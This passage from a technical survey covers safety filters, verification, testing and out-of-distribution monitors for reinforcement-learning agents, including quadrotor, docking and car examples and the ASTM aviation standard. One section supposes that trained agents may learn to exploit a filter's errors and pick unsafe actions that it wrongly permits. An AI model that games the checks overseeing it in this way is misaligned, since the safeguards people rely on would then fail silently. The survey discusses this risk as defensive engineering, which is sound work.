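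They therefore trained a safety critic and a fallback policy, and built two filters from them. The value-based filter used only the critic's estimate. The rollout-based filter simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback policy for up to 100 steps, and normally let the agent act only if the car came safely to a stop. A stopped car stays safe in these tasks, so this check doesn't depend on the critic's accuracy. The agents trained with SAC for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle, with five runs per method. The comparison methods were SAC without a filter, where a violation ended the episode, and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO).

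The rollout-based filter had no violations in either task. The value-based filter had some, but fewer than either method without a filter. On Goal, both filtered agents reached about the same return as unfiltered SAC. CPO's return was much lower at that point, though it caught up with longer training. On Circle, the agent with the rollout-based filter learned faster than the others and ended with a clearly higher return. The agent with the value-based filter roughly matched unfiltered SAC.

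Oh and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the tasks. On Circle, driving faster brings more reward but makes hitting the wall more likely, so an unfiltered agent spends much of its training crashing. On Goal, the shortest path often avoids the obstacles anyway, so the filter has less to prevent.

These results show that filtering need not reduce performance, but they don't fully test the theorem, because neither filter was perfect. The comparison also leaves out the training needed to build the filter. Its fallback policy trained for two million steps, which is 20 times the training time on Goal and about 13 times that on Circle. This extra training is easier to justify if the same filter serves many tasks.

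### Comparisons with a filter added later

The Safety Gymnasium experiments don't show whether an agent does better when trained with the filter on than when the same filter is added after training. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues made this comparison on a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables. The quadrotor had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds while staying within limits on its position, speed and tilt. In the final test, a predictive filter enforced these limits for every agent.

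Their full method made three changes to training with PPO. The filter corrected the agent's actions, the agent received a penalty proportional to the squared size of each correction, and training runs started only in states from which the filter could find a safe plan. The last change matters because a filter can't guarantee safety from a state where no safe plan exists.

With the filter on, the average return out of a maximum of 250 was 200 for an agent trained by ordinary PPO, 210 for one trained with a well-chosen penalty for violating the limits, and 214 for the full method. The full method's gain was small compared with the standard deviation of about 14 across runs and starting points. The differences in smoothness and safety were larger. The full method's motor commands changed less than half as fast as ordinary PPO's, which reduced chattering. During training, it violated the limits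 in 0.22% of steps, compared with 83% for ordinary PPO. The remaining violations occurred because this version of the filter allowed small breaches so that it could always find an action.

Filtered agents also learned from less experience. Those trained with both filtering and safe starts reached 80% of their final return in a tenth as many training steps as ordinary PPO. However, each step took about five times as long, because the filter had to search for a plan. With a slower, more detailed simulator, the difference in computing time was only about 13%.

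Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also trained agents in that simulator and flew each one five times on a real quadrotor, where the maximum possible return was 375. Ordinary PPO with the filter added after training got 264, while the full method got 316. A baseline with a large penalty for violations got 312, achieving most of the gain over ordinary PPO without a filter in training.

The advantage was much larger in the robot game from *Turning Safety into Competence*. Two simulated four-legged robots each tried to reach the opponent's end of a small field, and a robot lost immediately if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. In a second version, one robot attacked and the other defended. The paper's method trained a safety filter, then trained the playing policies inside the filtered environment without an override penalty. Four comparison methods trained without the filter, and the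 researchers tested each with and without it at deployment. The table gives the percentage of games won against the pool of all these players, with five training runs per method.

| Training method | Symmetric game, no filter | Symmetric game, filter added | Attack and defence, no filter | Attack and defence, filter added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run ends at a violation | 56.0 | 51.3 | 68.1 | 46.0 |
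| Fixed penalty for violations | 52.8 | 53.5 | 51.4 | 41.6 |
| CPO | 37.6 | 40.5 | 22.3 | 30.6 |
| Lagrangian penalty | 37.2 | 44.6 | 63.0 | 49.5 |
| Filter on in training | not tested | 76.5 | not tested | 77.5 |

Adding the filter after training made every method safer in the symmetric game but did little to raise win rates. In the attack-and-defence game, three of the four methods won less often with the filter than without it. Their policies kept proposing actions that the filter had to change. With the filter added, the agent trained with the Lagrangian penalty avoided violations in 91.5% of symmetric games, compared with 90% for the agent trained with the filter. It still won far fewer of those games, so better safety alone can't explain the difference in wins.

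On real robots, the filter-trained policies played against a human, scoring in seven of ten attempts and defending successfully in seven of ten. The best comparison method, which had no filter in these trials, scored in five and defended successfully in six. Ten trials per role are too few to show a clear advantage.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) reports a benefit in a different setting, where the agent chooses both an action and how long to wait before the next one, and longer waits save communication. Without the override and its penalty, the average wait fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 on a cart-pole and from 0.281 to 0.222 on a quadrotor. The experiment removed both together, so it doesn't show which of them helped.

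### What happens when the filter comes off

The optimality claim applies only if the filter stays on. In the filtered environment, proposing to accelerate at 2 m/s² towards the obstacle is just as good as proposing to brake at 0.33 m/s², because the car does the same thing in both cases, so training doesn't favor the safe proposal. If an engineer removes the filter, an agent that learned to propose accelerating crashes, while one that learned to propose braking can still stop in time.

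An override penalty makes the agent prefer a safe proposal to an unsafe one that the filter would replace with it. The penalty need not reduce the task reward the agent can earn, since the agent can avoid every penalty by proposing what the filter would have executed anyway. But in practice, a heavy penalty can make an agent too cautious, probably because many algorithms add randomness to their proposals, so an agent near the safety boundary is sometimes penalized by accident and learns to stay away from it.

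Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured the effect of removing the filter from their simulated quadrotor. The table gives average returns out of 250.

| Training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| Filter, override penalty weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, override penalty weight 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, override penalty weight 10 | 211 | 211 |
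| Filter, override penalty weight 100 | 202 | 202 |

The agent with the best filtered result was almost useless without the filter. A weight of 10 removed this dependence and barely reduced the return, but every agent still violated some limits without the filter. The unfiltered agent's return of 222 isn't a fair baseline for measuring how much safety reduces the return. The figure of eight extended slightly beyond the permitted area, so an agent had to leave that area to follow it exactly.

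Hamilton and colleagues found that agents' dependence on the filter varied between training runs. They used PPO to train agents for two-dimensional docking with a filter that switched to a backup controller. In one version, the filter simulated the backup controller to decide when to switch. Agents trained without a penalty for being overridden succeeded in 92% of attempts with the filter on and 34% with it off. With the penalty, the rates were 73% and 46%. In three-dimensional docking, agents trained with the penalty did about equally well with the filter on (89%) and off (92%).

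A test for dependence on the filter has to count violations as well as completed tasks. In another version of the experiment, the filter used a safe set that the designers had defined in advance. Agents trained without an override penalty had success rates of 85% and 83%, so they seemed independent of the filter, but success only required the spacecraft to dock slowly enough at the end. With the filter off, these agents broke a speed limit in an average of 155 of 230 steps. Agents trained with the penalty broke one only about once per attempt.

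Hamilton and colleagues found that agents trained without a filter but with a penalty for violations were consistently among the best. They recommend a filter with an override penalty when training itself has to be safe. Agents learned better with filters that switch at the last moment than with filters that make small corrections earlier, probably because the agents could explore more freely. They conclude that PPO benefits more from a filter than SAC does, but this is less certain because SAC hardly ever docked in two dimensions under any setting, and the task's designers had chosen the rewards with PPO in mind.

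Their study also gives reason to be careful with claims about safe training methods in general. When they tried to reproduce earlier work, they found comparisons in which only the safe method had easier starting positions or well-tuned settings. Almost all the claimed improvements disappeared once they corrected for this.

An agent should usually train with the filter on if the filter will stay on in use. If the agent trains in a simulator and will later act without a filter, a penalty for violations may work just as well.

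### When the filter is too cautious or makes mistakes

If a filter uses a smaller safe set but allows every action that stays inside it, most of the proof still holds. Learning is safe, and the agent can approach the best policy within the smaller set. The loss compared with the best safe policy is permanent. For example, the barrier function from the second section makes the car brake harder than necessary, and training cannot recover the lost speed. The agent can never reach a goal if the only route to it lies outside the smaller set.

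A cautious filter can still be a reason to train with it on. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues saw a larger gain over ordinary PPO on the real quadrotor (20%) than in simulation (about 7%). They suggest that the real quadrotor's filter was more cautious and so changed the effects of the agent's actions more, which left an agent that had never trained with it less prepared.

Errors in the other direction are more dangerous. In the previous section, a critic that overestimated the car's margin let it hold its speed for one step too many. An agent rewarded for speed may learn to exploit that error, because during training it searches for whatever brings more reward in the filtered environment, including unsafe actions that the filter wrongly permits. Even if the filter is wrong about only one action in 10,000, a trained agent may choose that action on every run.

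The strength of this incentive depends on how much reward the agent loses when it fails. If a crash ends the run, the agent loses all later reward, so training discourages the actions that caused the crash. But a large enough gain could outweigh that loss, just as it could outweigh the crash penalty in the first section.

None of these experiments directly tests whether agents learn to exploit a filter's errors. Oh and colleagues' value-based filter allowed some violations, and the robots trained with a learned filter broke a safety rule in about 10% of their simulated games. These failures could just as easily be accidents or caused by the opponent as the result of reward-seeking. A direct test would run the same filter with a random policy and a fully trained one, and compare how often the filter fails with each. Without such a test of a given filter, a low failure rate early in training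 is weak evidence that the filter will still work once the agent is good at its task.

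## What must be verified before a filtered agent is deployed?

A policy trained with reinforcement learning has no safety guarantee of its own. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists the guarantees that come with different ways of learning a controller, and its entry for model-free reinforcement learning is "none intrinsic". Proving after training that a large neural network will never choose a harmful action is usually impractical.

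A filter makes the safety proof simpler because the induction in the first section holds for any proposed action, so the proof doesn't depend on the policy. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out that checking the filter doesn't get harder as the policy gets more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat the check when they change the policy. ("Run-time assurance" is the usual name for safety filtering in aviation.) They add that a filter is no substitute for having some confidence in the policy itself.

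### What the proof takes for granted

A filter prevents only the failures that its designer thought of. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish verification ("Did we build the system right?") from validation ("Did we build the right system?"). Verification can prove that a filter keeps a car from ever touching a wall, but the car could still hit a cyclist if the designer left cyclists out of the failure set. No calculation will reveal that omission, so people who know the application have to review the specification.

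The next two requirements are that the model covers the operating conditions and that the safe set is invariant. The second depends on the first, as the invented car shows. Its barrier function was h = gap − v²/4, for brakes that deliver 2 m/s². To check that the set where h ≥ 0 is invariant, engineers look at its edge and ask whether some available action stops h from falling. Under full braking, the gap and v²/4 both shrink by v metres per second, so h stays constant and the set is invariant. If the brakes deliver only 1.9 m/s², 5% less than assumed, v²/4 shrinks by only 0.95v per second. At 6 m/s, h then falls by 0.3 m per second even under full braking, so the car leaves the set and the proof no longer holds. The remedy, as in the first section, is to calculate with the weakest brakes that could occur.

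The fallback policy also has to work on the real machine. Many fallbacks end with the system at rest, and Hobbs and colleagues note that the slightest push can take a system out of a set of resting states. Engineers should therefore show that the fallback brings the system back after a disturbance. If the filter simulates the fallback while running, it usually checks only separate moments. With checks half a second apart, a car at 6 m/s travels 3 m between them, so the filter could miss a narrow post. Checking more often helps, but predictions still become less accurate as the simulated recovery gets longer.

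The filter also needs a margin for errors in the state estimate. If the distance sensor may be wrong by half a metre, the filter must treat a reading of 10 m as 9.5 m. In the stepwise model, this lowers the highest allowed acceleration from −0.33 to −0.67 m/s².

Finally, the filter has to finish its calculation before the next action is due. Suppose the car at 10 m keeps moving at 6 m/s for one half-second step because the filter is still calculating. The gap shrinks to 7 m, but the car needs 7.5 m to stop, so it crashes. The deadline therefore applies to the longest possible computing time, not the average. Deadlines are a particular problem for predictive filters, whose search may take longer in some states than in others.

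### Checking a learned filter

A learned filter has to meet the same requirements, but nobody wrote down the rule that it follows. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* proposes a way to keep the rule simple enough to check. Its starting point is a predictive filter for a linear system, in which the next state is Ax + Bu, where x is the state, u is the action, and A and B are fixed matrices. The search for a safe plan is then a quadratic program:

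minimise ½yᵀPy + qᵀy subject to Hy + b ≥ 0.

In an ordinary predictive filter, y is the list of planned actions. P and q express the aim of staying close to the agent's proposal, so the designer already knows them. H and b describe how the system moves and which states are allowed, and engineers normally calculate them from A and B. The new method learns H and b instead. H is the same in every state, while b is a linear function of the state plus a constant. In the experiments, y had four entries and there were 30 constraints, so the filter for a cart-pole with four state variables has only 270 learned numbers.

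The learned filter repeats its calculation a fixed number of times, for instance ten, so its computing time is predictable, whereas an ordinary solver continues until the answer stops changing.

The algorithm PPO trains the filter as if it were an agent that sees the system's state and a proposed action and chooses the action to execute. The reward has five parts:

- a fixed penalty for breaking a limit
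- a penalty proportional to the squared size of the override
- a bonus for leaving the proposal almost unchanged
- a bonus for every step that the run continues
- a penalty if a severe violation ends the run

The last two are there because a filter could otherwise learn to end a run early to escape later penalties.

After training, the proposed check finds the farthest that the filtered action could take the system outside a chosen safe set in one step, from any state in the set and for any action the agent might propose. If the filtered action never takes the system outside the set, then by induction a system that starts in the set stays there forever.

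For example, suppose the filter only has to keep the car at or below 6 m/s. The car's speed after a half-second step is v + 0.5a, so the exact limit on acceleration is 12 − 2v. A learned limit of 11.9 − 2v allows speeds up to 5.95 m/s, so the filter passes with 0.05 m/s to spare, but a learned limit of 12.1 − 2v allows speeds up to 6.05 m/s, so the filter fails. Tests with an agent that accelerates gently near the speed limit would miss that error.

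The real search is much harder, because the filter's action is itself the solution of an optimisation problem. The paper replaces that inner problem with the conditions its solution must satisfy. The combined problem can have many local worst cases, so a solver might miss the true one. The paper therefore suggests solving a simplified version whose worst case is at least as bad as the true one. If that worst case involves no violation, the filter passes. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the filter may be unsafe or the simplification may be too crude.

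The certificate has several limitations:

- The filter can learn without a model, but the check needs A and B. It also covers only linear systems. The simulated cart-pole was nonlinear, so a certificate for a linear approximation wouldn't cover it.
- The proof assumes that the solver reaches the exact solution, which ten repetitions may not achieve.
- It assumes that the learned problem has a solution in every safe state, which engineers would have to establish separately.

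The paper reports no completed certificate for any of its trained filters, so the evidence for their safety comes from simulations. The simulations covered three systems with two or four state variables, with 100 runs for each setting. The proposed actions came from a standard controller with added noise, not from a reinforcement-learning agent. The learned filter had no violations in any setting. When the cart-pole had to hold a fixed position under the strongest noise, it broke its limits in 85% of steps without a filter and in 9.6% with an ordinary neural network as the filter. A conventional predictive filter failed because its solver found no solution. With little noise, the conventional filter changed the proposed actions less than the learned one did, but on the cart-pole it needed about 36 times as much computation per step.

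### How much can sampled tests show?

A hundred independent runs without a violation rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3% per run. If the true rate were 3%, all 100 runs would still succeed about 5% of the time. In general, n clean runs give an upper limit on the failure rate of about 3/n.

Testing alone isn't enough for the most serious risks. Hobbs and colleagues cite commercial aviation's threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure, which is one in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing would take about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

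The statistical limit also applies only to conditions like those in the tests, with the same source of proposals. A retrained agent may visit other states and may learn to exploit errors in the filter. Engineers would therefore have to test again after each retraining, which removes a main advantage of filters. They need both a formal proof and tests. The proof covers every possible proposal, including unforeseen ones, but only in the model. Tests on the real machine help engineers check the model's accuracy, because they include the friction, delays and sensor errors that it may have left out.

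### Searching for failures

Most random test runs cover situations that the agent handles well. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) introduced STARLA, which searches for failures instead. It starts with 1,500 random runs and uses a genetic algorithm to recombine and alter them over up to ten generations, favouring those that a classifier predicts will fail. It then executes the suspected failures to check which are real.

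STARLA searched for failures 20 times on each of two simple tasks. On a cart-pole, where crossing the end of the track counted as a failure, it found 2,367 failing runs on average, compared with 1,789 for random testing with the same number of executed runs. On a task in which a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, it found 466, compared with 390. Both agents failed often even under random testing, in about a third of the cart-pole runs and 13% of the car runs, so these results give little evidence of how well STARLA would find failures in an agent that rarely makes mistakes.

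The failing runs can still be useful for diagnosis. Decision trees trained on them produced rules for when the agent fails. Under one rule, failure is likely once the cart is near the right end of the track with the pole leaning far right, because the agent can then keep the pole up only by pushing the cart over the edge. This suggests the problem began earlier, when there was still room to correct the lean.

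STARLA tested agents without filters. Before deployment, engineers could run the same search for failures on the agent and filter together. Any failure they found would expose an error in the filter or in one of its assumptions.

Zolfagharian (2024) stresses in *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring* that testing can't find every failure. The thesis therefore combines the testing method STARLA with SMARLA, a monitor that predicts failures while the agent is running. SMARLA groups states with similar Q-values, which are the agent's estimates of the future reward for each action, and records which groups the agent has visited in the current run. A classifier trained on earlier safe and unsafe runs then estimates the probability of a failure. The monitor raises an alarm when the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for that probability reaches 50%.

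Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *SMARLA*, tested it on 1,000 simulated runs per task.

| Task | Failures predicted | False alarms | Average steps left before the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 99 of 99 | 11 | 104 |
| Car on a hill | 132 of 132 | 2 | 74 |
| Highway driving | 40 of 59 | 46 | 3 |

The two perfect scores come from the simplest tasks. In the highway task, where the agent could observe cars only within a certain range, SMARLA missed almost a third of the collisions, and some alarms came only one step before the crash. SMARLA needs examples of failures to learn from, an agent with a limited list of actions, and access to the agent's Q-values.

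SMARLA predicts failure instead of comparing observed behaviour with learned behaviour, so it isn't a safety wrapper in the sense used here. Its predictions depend on the Q-value patterns that preceded earlier failures also preceding later ones. After a semantic shift, those patterns may no longer precede failures, because the Q-values reflect the dynamics from training.

### Safety cases

Because no single proof or test can show that a system is ready, developers of safety-critical systems usually combine their evidence in a safety case, which Hodge and colleagues describe as documented evidence with a structured chain of arguments. Developers start from the hazards of the whole system and work out what each component must do to prevent them. For the car, one requirement could be that the filter always keeps the speed low enough for the brakes to stop the car within the free distance. The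 evidence would include the proof of invariance, measurements of the real brakes, and the longest computing time. Hodge and colleagues also want independent testers to verify a learned model before deployment.

They argue that a safety case must also show how the system will stay safe throughout its working life. Run-time monitoring must detect when the original assumptions no longer hold, and an update plan must say who responds and how. The detector is therefore part of the evidence, and Hodge and colleagues suggest that out-of-distribution detection can serve as an acceptance criterion for software. For example, a developer could refuse to deploy the car unless its wrapper detects a loss of half the braking force within one second in 99% of test runs, with at most one false alarm per 100 hours.

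Such a criterion has to allow enough time for a response. The hypothetical car needs at least 7.5 m to stop from 6 m/s. If its only response to an alarm is to stop, an alarm one second before a collision comes too late because only 6 m remain, however accurate the detector is.

A detector of unfamiliar situations must be tested on several kinds of them. Hodge and colleagues use traffic signs as an example. A Chinese sign lies outside the operational design domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign lies inside that domain, but the training data may contain too few examples of it. A system may also fail to learn a sign because of the way it was trained. A detector that passes a test with foreign signs may still miss the other two problems.

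### Aviation practice

Aviation has a standard based on the idea of a filter. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), from the international standards organisation ASTM, revises a 2017 edition and is mainly for unmanned aircraft. It covers functions that manufacturers can't certify in the traditional way, such as those based on machine learning. Four trusted components surround the untrusted function. The safety monitor and the recovery function correspond to a filter's monitor and fallback policy, and a switch transfers control to the recovery function. The fourth component, the input manager, checks incoming data before the others use it, for example by testing whether independent measurements are consistent with known models of behaviour.

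The monitor acts at a threshold derived from the bounds that the aircraft must not cross. Crossing a bound counts as a failure of the whole system, even if the untrusted function caused it.

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, some of whom helped write the revision, explain its reasoning in *ASTM F3269*. The trusted components need the same level of assurance that the untrusted function would have needed without them. If an autopilot error could destroy the aircraft, the monitor and recovery function must meet the strictest requirements. This approach still saves effort because these components are usually simpler than the autopilot.

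Nagarajan and colleagues also describe a systematic check of coverage. Engineers list the conditions in which the untrusted function is meant to operate. For each one, they need a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, they must develop it or prohibit operation in those conditions. For example, if a drone's recovery function is to land but part of its route crosses open water, it needs another recovery function for that part or a different route.

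Manufacturers write the resulting requirements into the aircraft's specification and verify them there. ASTM expects this to make the untrusted function easier to change after certification. That would suit reinforcement learning, since developers often retrain their agents. The standard's examples include a machine-learning autopilot, but when ASTM published the standard, no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with such functions.

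### Filters on real machines

Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue by a filter in operational use. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 during a turn at almost nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 feet in under ten seconds. A system called Auto GCAS, which monitors whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground, then levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. In describing the rescue, Hobbs and colleagues don't report how often the system intervenes in general.

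This was a filter around a human pilot, not a reinforcement-learning agent. The physical tests of learned agents described in earlier sections were much smaller, with five flights per agent for the quadrotor and ten trials per role for the robots that played against a human. Even ten trials without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 26%.

A filter's good record with human pilots doesn't necessarily carry over to learned agents, because an agent may rely on the filter far more often. If one override in a million goes wrong, the risk is tiny for a pilot who needs the filter once a year. But some agents in Krasowski and colleagues' benchmark needed an override at about half of their steps. At ten decisions per second, such an agent would average one failed override about every 56 hours.

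## How does a wrapper notice that the world no longer behaves as the agent learned?

A safety wrapper has to check whether a basic filter's model still matches the world, because the filter doesn't check this itself. Most wrappers for reinforcement learning predict what should happen next and compare the prediction with what happens.

Suppose the invented car is travelling at 6 m/s and brakes fully for half a second. In training, this took about 1 m/s off its speed, so a model of normal driving predicts 5 m/s. On a wet road the speed drops only to 5.5 m/s, so the prediction is off by 0.5 m/s. The wrapper has to decide whether this error is ordinary noise or a sign that the road has changed.

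### Detection by prediction failure

Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, call this approach "anomaly detection by prediction failure". A typical version has four steps:

1. The trained agent runs under normal conditions, and the designer records each state, action and next state.
2. A model learns from most of these records to predict the next state.
3. The designer sets a threshold based on the model's errors on the remaining records.
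4. In use, the wrapper compares each new state with the prediction and raises an alarm if the error is above the threshold.

This procedure needs no examples of changes such as wet roads or worn brakes, which helps because nobody can list every possible change in advance. Unlike SMARLA in the previous section, it also works with any policy.

The designer also chooses how far ahead the model predicts. Slow sensor drift barely changes each reading, so a one-step forecast is still nearly right. The drift adds up over 20 steps, and Danesh and Fern found that longer forecasts helped more with sensor drift than with sudden faults. But the model's own errors also add up over a long forecast, so many later detectors predict only one step.

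### Why single states are not enough

A simpler detector would learn which states are normal and raise an alarm in any other state. It would probably miss the change on the wet road. After half a second of braking, the car is moving at 5.5 m/s with 7.25 m to go, which is an ordinary state for a car approaching an obstacle. The state is odd only because the car was moving at 6 m/s a moment earlier and braked fully. A detector therefore has to consider the state, action and next state together to notice a semantic shift.

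Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, found this problem in simulated robots. On a cart-pole task, the agent corrected even strong disturbances so well that it lost hardly any reward. The cart and pole stayed in familiar states, so detectors that used only states did badly. Each normal run also began with a short movement into a stable position. This phase made up only a small part of the data, so these detectors rated it as more suspicious than the real disturbance later in the run.

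Comparing transitions has the opposite weakness. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) points out that an agent can enter unfamiliar territory where every transition is still predictable. For example, if a car trained in a city now drives on a mountain road, its brakes may work exactly as before, so a transition model detects nothing unusual.

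A transition model can also reveal some sensory shifts. If the speedometer's readings arrive one second late, each reading looks plausible by itself but doesn't fit the action the car has just taken.

### Which action should the wrapper record?

A filter complicates this comparison. If the agent proposes to accelerate and the filter brakes instead, a wrapper that receives only the proposal will treat the override as a fault.

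The wrapper should receive the command that leaves the filter, not the action that the brakes carry out, even if a sensor could measure that action. The wrapper needs the command because a mismatch between the command and its effect reveals a brake fault. When Mittag and colleagues simulate a stuck actuator in their tests, they give the detector only the command.

The model's predictions also depend on its training records. If the car rarely braked fully in normal runs, the model has little data on what full braking does, so its predictions are least reliable in an emergency. Designers can avoid this by including the fallback policy's manoeuvres in the recorded runs.

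### An ensemble that makes many guesses

Haider and colleagues' detector, PEDM (probabilistic ensemble dynamics model), consists of five neural networks, each trained on a different random sample of the recorded transitions. From the current state and action, each network predicts an average and a spread for every variable in the next state. The spread represents randomness in the environment.

PEDM then draws 200 possible next states from each network's prediction, which gives 1,000 guesses. Its score is the error of the best guess:

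min over guesses i of (1/n) Σ_j (ŝ_ij − s′_j)².

Here n is the number of state variables, ŝ_ij is guess i for variable j, and s′_j is the observed value. One guess close to the observed state is enough for a low score. Haider and colleagues also tried the average, median and largest error, but the smallest worked best. A version that used only the spread of the guesses, without comparing them to the observed state, did worse, probably because the networks often make the same confident mistake in an unfamiliar situation.

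Taking the best guess has a drawback, since with enough guesses one will land near almost any outcome. Suppose speed were the car's only state variable, and the networks predicted 5 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.2. About six of the 1,000 guesses would be above 5.5 m/s, and the closest guess would usually be within 0.01 m/s of the speed on the wet road. The score would be almost zero, and PEDM would miss the change. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that this could happen but didn't see it in their tests. Their robots had 5 to 23 state variables, and a guess has to be close on all of them to get a low score.

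The researchers tried three thresholds: the average error on held-out normal data, the largest error on that data, and 1.5 times the largest. None was best on every task. The largest error worked reasonably well where runs lasted 150 or 200 steps, but it was too high for a simulated running robot whose runs lasted 1,000 steps. More held-out steps mean more chances for a rare, large error, so this threshold depends on how much data the designer collects.

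### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction avoids that dependence by using the rank of an error instead of its size. The designer sorts the errors from, say, 1,000 normal transitions from smallest to largest and sets the threshold at the 950th. About 5% of future normal transitions will have errors above it. The errors can follow any distribution, but the new transitions must come from the same source as the old ones. Steps from a single run resemble one another, so the result holds only approximately if the 1,000 transitions come from a few runs.

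Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, combine this threshold with conditional variational autoencoders. Given the current state, such a network compresses the next state into a short code and then reconstructs it. It learns to do this well for states that normally follow the current one. If the car brakes at 6 m/s and is then travelling at 5.5 m/s instead of 5, the reconstruction should be worse than usual.

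The detector uses several of these networks and raises an alarm only if every network's reconstruction error reaches the threshold. It doesn't take the action as a separate input because the designer assumes a fixed policy, under which the state determines the action. A filter that overrides the agent's actions breaks that assumption unless it was also on when the designer recorded the data and still responds in the same way.

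Prashant and colleagues calibrate their method only on normal transitions. This can limit false alarms, but it can't guarantee a true-positive rate (a minimum share of shifts detected), as they say their method does. If a road is 1% more slippery than usual, the errors look almost the same as on a normal road, so any threshold with few false alarms will usually miss the change.

Even a valid limit on false alarms may be too weak if it applies to each step separately. If 5% of normal steps trigger an alarm and the car makes two decisions per second, it gets a false alarm every ten seconds on average. A much higher threshold would prevent this, but the wrapper would also miss moderate errors such as the one on the wet road.

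### Combining evidence from several steps

The wet road causes an error in the same direction at every braking step, while random errors tend to cancel out over time. A detector can therefore tell the two apart by combining the errors from several steps.

One way is a t-test, which divides the average error by its own uncertainty:

t = average error / (standard deviation / √n),

where n is the number of steps. If the car's errors average 0.5 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.2, t is 5 after four steps and 10 after 16. Gardille and Ahmad (2024), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via OOD Dynamics Detection in Autonomous Driving System*, aim to detect subtle changes in the dynamics with few false alarms. According to Hodge and colleagues, their method trains a neural network to predict transitions, uses an adapted t-test to compare its output with the current state, and applies a threshold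 to the result. Gardille and Ahmad have tried it in preliminary tests in CARLA, a driving simulator.

Mittag and colleagues instead average a score over the last 20 steps. Their detector, ACTI, has two models. The forward model predicts how the state will change after an action, and the reverse model starts from the new state and predicts the step back to the old one, given the same action. Each model's errors on normal data determine how likely it considers a new transition. ACTI compares the two likelihoods:

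c_t = log q_forward(s′ | s, a) − log q_reverse(s | s′, a).

Some transitions are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong. If both models predict such a transition poorly, subtracting one model's value from the other's should remove that difficulty from the score.

ACTI then measures how far c_t is from its normal value at that point in a run:

z_t = |c_t − μ_t| / σ_t,

where μ_t and σ_t are the average and standard deviation of c_t at step t of normal runs. The score is the average of the last 20 values of z_t, and the alarm threshold is the 95th percentile of the scores from a separate set of normal runs.

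Subtracting the likelihoods can also remove the evidence of a fault. On the wet road, the forward model predicts that the car will lose 1 m/s, but it loses only 0.5. The reverse model starts at 5.5 m/s and predicts that the speed before braking was 6.5, but it was 6. Both models are wrong by 0.5 m/s, so if they predict the same amount of noise, the two likelihoods are equal, c_t is zero as on a dry road, and ACTI doesn't detect the change. Real dynamics are less symmetrical than this, but Mittag and colleagues still found no benefit from the reverse model in their experiments. They recommend a version that uses only the forward model.

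The other parts of the score also have drawbacks. Comparing each step with the same step of normal runs works if every run starts in a similar way, as in their simulations, but a car on a long drive has no typical step 300. At two steps per second, a 20-step average covers ten seconds, but the invented car needs only three seconds to stop from 6 m/s on a dry road, so most of the steps in the average would come from before it started braking.

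### CUSUM

The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, doesn't use a fixed window. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for detecting changes in a stream of measurements. The detector keeps a running sum:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k).

Here z_t is the latest error divided by the usual size of the noise. The detector subtracts a small slack k at every step and raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a threshold h. Under normal conditions the errors average zero, so the slack keeps pulling the sum back to zero. The sum can't go below zero, so a long period without errors doesn't delay a later alarm.

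For the car, let z_t be the predicted loss of speed minus the observed loss, divided by a noise level of 0.2 m/s. The slack is 0.5 and the threshold is 5. The car is travelling at 6 m/s, 10 m from the obstacle, and brakes fully. The model predicts a loss of 1 m/s per step, but the car loses only 0.5 m/s on the wet road. At each step, z_t is therefore (1 − 0.5) / 0.2 = 2.5, which adds 2 to the sum after subtracting the slack. The table leaves out random noise.

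| Braking step | Speed | Distance left | Error in noise units | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 m/s | 10 m | none | 0 |
| 1 | 5.5 m/s | 7.25 m | 2.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 m/s | 4.75 m | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 4.5 m/s | 2.5 m | 2.5 | 6 |

The detector correctly identifies the change at the third step, within a second and a half, but by then the car has travelled 7.5 m and only 2.5 m remain. Stopping from 4.5 m/s on this road takes another 9 m in the stepwise model, or about 10 m under continuous braking, so the car crashes.

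A lower threshold would raise the alarm sooner but cause more false alarms. If the noise is normally distributed and independent from step to step, a standard approximation gives about one false alarm every eight minutes for a threshold of 5. Doubling the threshold to 10 extends the interval to about 20 hours, but the alarm on the wet road would then come at the sixth step, after the car has hit the obstacle in the fifth.

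The slack determines which changes the detector ignores. A slack of 0.5 corresponds to 0.1 m/s per step here, so a road that weakens braking by less than that doesn't make the sum grow steadily. A smaller slack would catch weaker effects but let random errors build up more easily.

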